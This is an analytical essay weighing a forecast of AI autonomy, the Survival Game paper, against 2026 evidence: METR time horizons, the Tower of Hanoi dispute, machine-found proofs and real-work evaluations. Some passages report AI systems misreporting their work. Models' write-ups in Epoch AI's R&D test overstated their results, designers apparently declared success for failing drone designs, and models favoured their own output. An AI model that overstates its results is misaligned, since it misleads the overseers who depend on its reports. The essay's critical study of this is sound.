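Behavioural tests don't show how a model gets its answers, but researchers can sometimes find out by examining the network's internal workings. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

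The network turned each number into an angle. To add a and b, it combined their sines and cosines with the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), where w sets how fast the angle turns. It then scored each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. Using several values of w at once widened the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-best scores. The researchers confirmed this account by deleting parts of the calculation. This is a grasp of the mechanism by any reasonable standard, although nobody programmed the method in.

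Large language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. Vafa and colleagues cite Nikankin and others, who found that language models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each narrow down the answer. For example, one rule might put the sum of a number in the twenties and one in the thirties between 50 and 68, and another might give the last digit. For 23 + 36 the last digit is 9, and only 59 fits. For 23 + 39 the last digit is 2, which leaves 52 and 62, so the model needs another rule.

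Enough such rules can give the right answer to every sum within a range, even if no single step amounts to addition. Whether that counts as grasping addition depends on whether the rules also work outside that range. The method taught in school works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step, while rules about two-digit numbers don't work for twenty-digit ones.

*MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether models grasp arithmetic or imitate it by changing the rules and asking models to follow the new ones. Some of the models tested came from the Qwen2.5 series, and the line behind the 10^26 figure also came from larger and smaller models in that series. The 32-billion-parameter version adapted partly but still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and weaker models did so even more often. The group's description of memorised answers therefore fits its own models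 fairly well, at least for arithmetic.

Looking inside the network has problems too. Researchers usually train a simple formula to read some quantity, such as a force, from the network's internal activity. If the formula works, that shows the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers also have to know in advance what to look for, as Liu and colleagues point out. This is easy with Newton's law, but nobody has a similar law for writing a good contract.

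### A dispute about towers and boats

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles became large enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the solution method. The researchers took this as evidence that models are limited in following logical steps.

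The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the test required the model to list them all. The table shows how often a player who knows the method perfectly would finish without an error, given a small chance of error on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Flawless runs with one slip per 1,000 moves | With one slip per 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
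| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically none | 4% |

Such a player would appear to collapse between 8 and 12 disks. Supplying the method wouldn't help, since the player already knows it.

Alex Lawsen made further objections in a reply the same month. The longest solutions needed more text than the models could output. Some of the boat puzzles in the test, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, had no solution, yet models lost marks for not solving them. In a few informal trials, models did well at 15 disks when he asked them to write a program that prints the moves instead of listing the moves themselves.

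The format doesn't explain all the failures. Models began to fail at eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily within the limit. They also failed at a boat puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. They sometimes made their first error earlier on larger towers than on smaller ones, which we wouldn't expect if they slipped at a constant rate. The Apple team found real weaknesses, but its headline result didn't separate understanding from the patience and accuracy needed to write out thousands of moves.

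### Checking in place of understanding

Zhan and colleagues hold that a system must fully understand a task's mechanism to reach the Autonomous Level, but their definitions don't require this. A system that is right one time in ten on every problem qualifies, whether it succeeds by insight or by informed guessing. However, the Survival Game assumes a perfect check on every answer, and outside the game the system needs tools to provide that check.

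Tools can make up for much missing insight. Huang and colleagues banned code from their test because a brute-force program makes many of the problems trivial. For the round table, a program can list all 720 ordered choices of three presenters, find that 20 meet the conditions, and report 1/36 without any idea about middle seats. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that adds parallel lines of investigation, compulsory reviews and software tools to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system solved 48% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, while the model alone solved 19%. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, so the scores themselves are unreliable, but the difference between them is large.

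This stops working on the same round-table problem if the model misreads the new condition as the old one. Its program will then count every group of three neighbours in any order, find 60 out of 720, and confirm the wrong answer of 1/12, because flawless code is answering the wrong question. A proof checker has the same limitation, since it guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted.

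A checker can't supply ideas either. *AutoformBench* (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, 341 tasks from advanced mathematics textbooks, with Lean to check the results. All nine models solved 129 of the tasks. For another 59, Lean kept out false solutions, but no model produced a correct one.

Without an outside check, a model has to rely on its own uncertainty to catch errors, and this is a poor substitute. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a model's uncertainty rises when it first makes up a fact but halves within a single token, although the text is already wrong. A common detector, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored follow-on inventions about 30% lower than first ones, even though there were nearly four times as many of them. The study tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models can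 do better when the error is already in their working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Flash spotting and correcting a mistake that researchers had planted there.

### What people manage without understanding

People often work alone with only a partial grasp of what they are doing. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and most drivers can't explain how their brakes work. People manage because the conditions are familiar, because earlier generations found rules that work, and because they can usually tell when something is wrong and call somebody who knows more.

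The history of scurvy shows the risk. By the early nineteenth century the Royal Navy had largely beaten the disease with lemon juice, but nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which seemed equivalent but contained far less of the vitamin. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so the mistake stayed hidden until men fell ill on an Arctic expedition in 1875. In Zhan and colleagues' terms, a slight change had called for a different response, and people who knew only that citrus worked could not tell.

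The navy had succeeded for decades without understanding the mechanism, so not all unsupervised work requires a full grasp of it. But in the 1860s the navy had no test of the new juice before sailors depended on it. An AI system in the same position needs either such a test or the ability to notice that its usual rule may no longer apply. The drone designers had such a test, using 200 trial drones, yet in 39 sessions they declared success for designs whose measured survival was well below the threshold.

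## Checking the forecast against AI's record to December 2026

Zhan and colleagues made three claims that readers can already compare with events. They said that mathematics, law and coding would need about 10^18 parameters, and 30 years of progress in chips, to reach the Autonomous Level. They called human supervision "essential" until a system reaches that level. They also said that reinforcement learning is practical only in fields where models come close to the Capable Level.

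The first claim allows for progress during the 30 years. Suppose a 72-billion-parameter model has a decay rate of 1.9 in mathematics, an illustrative value for a model approaching the Capable Level. A straight line from there to 3 at 10^18 parameters reaches 2.04 at a trillion parameters, roughly the size of the larger open models of 2026. The paper's line therefore implies that systems should by now be just inside the Capable Level and still need supervision.

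### Two results in mathematics and computer science

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

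Alpöge, a specialist, gave direction for at least part of the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

People seem to have contributed less to the other result. In the 3-SAT problem, each condition in a list names three yes-or-no variables and a value for each. A condition holds if at least one of the variables has its named value, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices for n variables takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that cleverer methods can shrink the exponent by only a constant factor.

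OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The exponent in its algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. The company reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, though people may have chosen the problem or written the paper.

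Both results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of most AI systems as "comparable to brute-force enumeration". With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,182 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A system that finds a long, correct proof has ruled out practically all the alternatives, and under the group's Infinity Assumption, its failure count on that problem is finite.

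However, they don't establish a low failure rate. If a company sets a model to work on 100 famous problems and it solves three, the three get the publicity, but the mean failure count depends mostly on the other 97. Results on more ordinary material are uneven, and even GPT-6 Astra failed many of the textbook tasks in *AutoformBench*. A failed proof search also wastes only computing time, so success in finding proofs is weak evidence about work in which failures do damage.

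### Code that people still review

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes its headline from a securities filing, which also reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. But Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, so the 90% describes supervised coding. In September the company estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, also under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

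*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a test from the coding company Cognition, comes closer to measuring whether anyone needs to review a model's code. It grades a model's changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of the models compared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), at 49.1%. A team that merged such a model's work without reviewing it would accept a lot of code that a maintainer would reject.

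AI's results differ even between the two best-measured fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The projection assumes that mathematics and coding require the same model size.

### How METR measures a time horizon

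The most widely used measure of AI progress in coding is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

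The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can score them. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the record to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of it exceeding about 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports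 that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the long-run doubling time at about six and a half months.

The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had measured human completion times. In May, METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

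In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

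Increasing task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why the 80% horizon is shorter

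Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so anyone who wants them to succeed 80% of the time has to assign shorter ones. When METR released its figures for GPT-5, the LessWrong user tdko noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Bengio and colleagues were describing something close to this stricter standard when they wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

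The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that METR's original data fit a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that the task would take a human. A long task has many steps, and one unrepaired failure ruins the whole task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), so it halves each time the task lengthens by T, as in radioactive decay.

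In Ord's model, the success rate is 80% when t is T × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 T. GPT-5's T is 137 minutes, which gives 44 minutes, longer than the 25 minutes METR measured. The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve, the kind METR fits, drawn through both measured points.

| Success required of GPT-5 | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
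| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

The last row matters most to someone who wants to let a system work unsupervised, but it is also the least certain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Ord's model is too optimistic for GPT-5 because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of failing in each minute were the same on every task, it would have failed all six runs on at most about 5% of these tasks. A second or third try therefore helps much less than a 50% success rate suggests.

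### From horizons to decay rates

Nobody appears to have published Survival Game scores for the leading models of 2026. The ranking method needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, which companies generally don't release for closed models. However, Ord's model allows a rough conversion from horizons.

Suppose the share of tasks longer than t falls as e^(−t/m), where m is the average task length. An agent with a 50% horizon of T has a success rate below some small p on tasks longer than T × log₂(1/p), and the share of such tasks is p^(T/(m ln 2)). The exponent is the b of the first section, so the decay rate, b + 1, is about 1 + 1.44 T/m. An agent reaches the Autonomous Level when its 50% horizon exceeds 1.4 times the average task length.

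| Average task | GPT-5 (2.3 hours) | Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.8, Limited | 5.3, Autonomous | 15, Autonomous |
| 40 hours | 1.1, Limited | 1.4, Limited | 2.4, Capable |

The table shows best cases. If newer models also have tasks on which they nearly always fail, as GPT-5 did, their real decay rates are lower, and a single impossible task would put any of them at the Limited Level. I would not read the table as evidence that Opus 4.6 could work alone. It shows that the level depends heavily on task length, and that in this mathematical model the decay rate rises with the horizon, which has been doubling in months. On the group's line, by contrast, a tenfold larger model gains only a few per cent.

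The same model gives an alternative to the 30-year forecast. If GPT-6 Astra completes a 40-hour task half the time, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Raising that horizon to 40 hours would take 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the current pace. With GPT-5's logistic curve, it would take 8.1 doublings, or 29 months. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but the alternative forecast is also an extrapolation, and it covers only well-specified tasks that software can score.

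### Work that fails outside the test suite

METR's November update also tested models on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

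Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings.

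The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias is bad at judging when to stop and ask for help, which is the ability an unsupervised system needs most.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated the results, so a manager who read only them would have been misled. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

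Companies' internal data point the same way. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' figures with estimates based on METR's chart:

| Company | 80% horizon on internal work | Estimate from METR's chart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | about 9 hours | 33 |
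| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The ratios are rough, because Naam had to infer the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index. The internal horizons may also understate progress over time, because employees tend to give better models harder work, while the tasks in a test suite stay the same. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it supports the paper's claim that people still need to supervise these systems.

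### Law

The forecast is hardest to check in law, because METR's horizons don't cover it and it has had no public result comparable to the two proofs. The best-known test of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Lawyers therefore had to check those products' answers, but the products predate the models discussed here, so the study doesn't show how often current ones fail.

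The paper groups law with mathematics and coding, but software cannot check a legal brief the way Lean checks a proof or a test suite checks code. A brief can follow every rule of form and still lose, the verdict may take a year, and competent judges disagree. If progress depends on how easily software can check an answer, law should fall behind the other two. If it depends on how structured the text is, as the paper argues, all three should advance together. So far, law seems to be falling behind, but the evidence on law is thin.

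### Reinforcement learning below the Capable Level

Zhan and colleagues argue that the resources reinforcement learning needs depend on how many attempts fail before one succeeds. At the Limited Level, the average number of failures is infinite, so training this way would be infeasible.

The argument fails because developers can limit a model to a fixed number of attempts at each problem and train it on the successful ones. The Survival Game places a system whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the Limited Level. Capped at 64 attempts per problem, that system solves 98% of the problems at least once, which gives it plenty to learn from. The paper describes the same technique in another training method, hard negative sampling, where the developer keeps the total finite by counting only a model's k worst errors on each case.

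Reinforcement learning had already worked on a benchmark where the group's scores were low. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school-level and competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. The Survival Game had placed models far from the Capable Level on GSM8K, but only because it didn't let them write out their working.

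The observation behind the claim has held up better than the explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, and noted that these fields suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. It warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. So the group was right about where the method would produce gains first.

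### More scaling, or the missing breakthrough?

No model behind these results can have had close to 10^18 parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, training one that large would take about 10^38 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26, which is a trillionth of that. Much of the improvement came instead from reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools.

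A defender of the paper could say that this was the breakthrough its authors had called for. Their projection describes what happens when models grow and the training recipe stays the same. The recipe changed, so on this reading nothing that happened in 2026 counts against the projection.

I don't find this convincing. They asked for breakthroughs in training very large models well, and on limited data. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was already in use when they wrote, and they cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Models could also already write out their reasoning and run code. Afterwards, developers mostly spent far more on methods that existed in February 2025, which is what scaling current AI ordinarily means. And if every success at a smaller size counts as a breakthrough, no success could contradict the forecast.

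The forecast was about reaching the Autonomous Level, and Epoch AI's tests show no sign that models have reached it across ordinary work. The record is evidence against extrapolating from parameter count, but it doesn't yet settle whether 30 years is too long. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish their full training methods, so some of the gains may have come from a new idea that outsiders don't know about.
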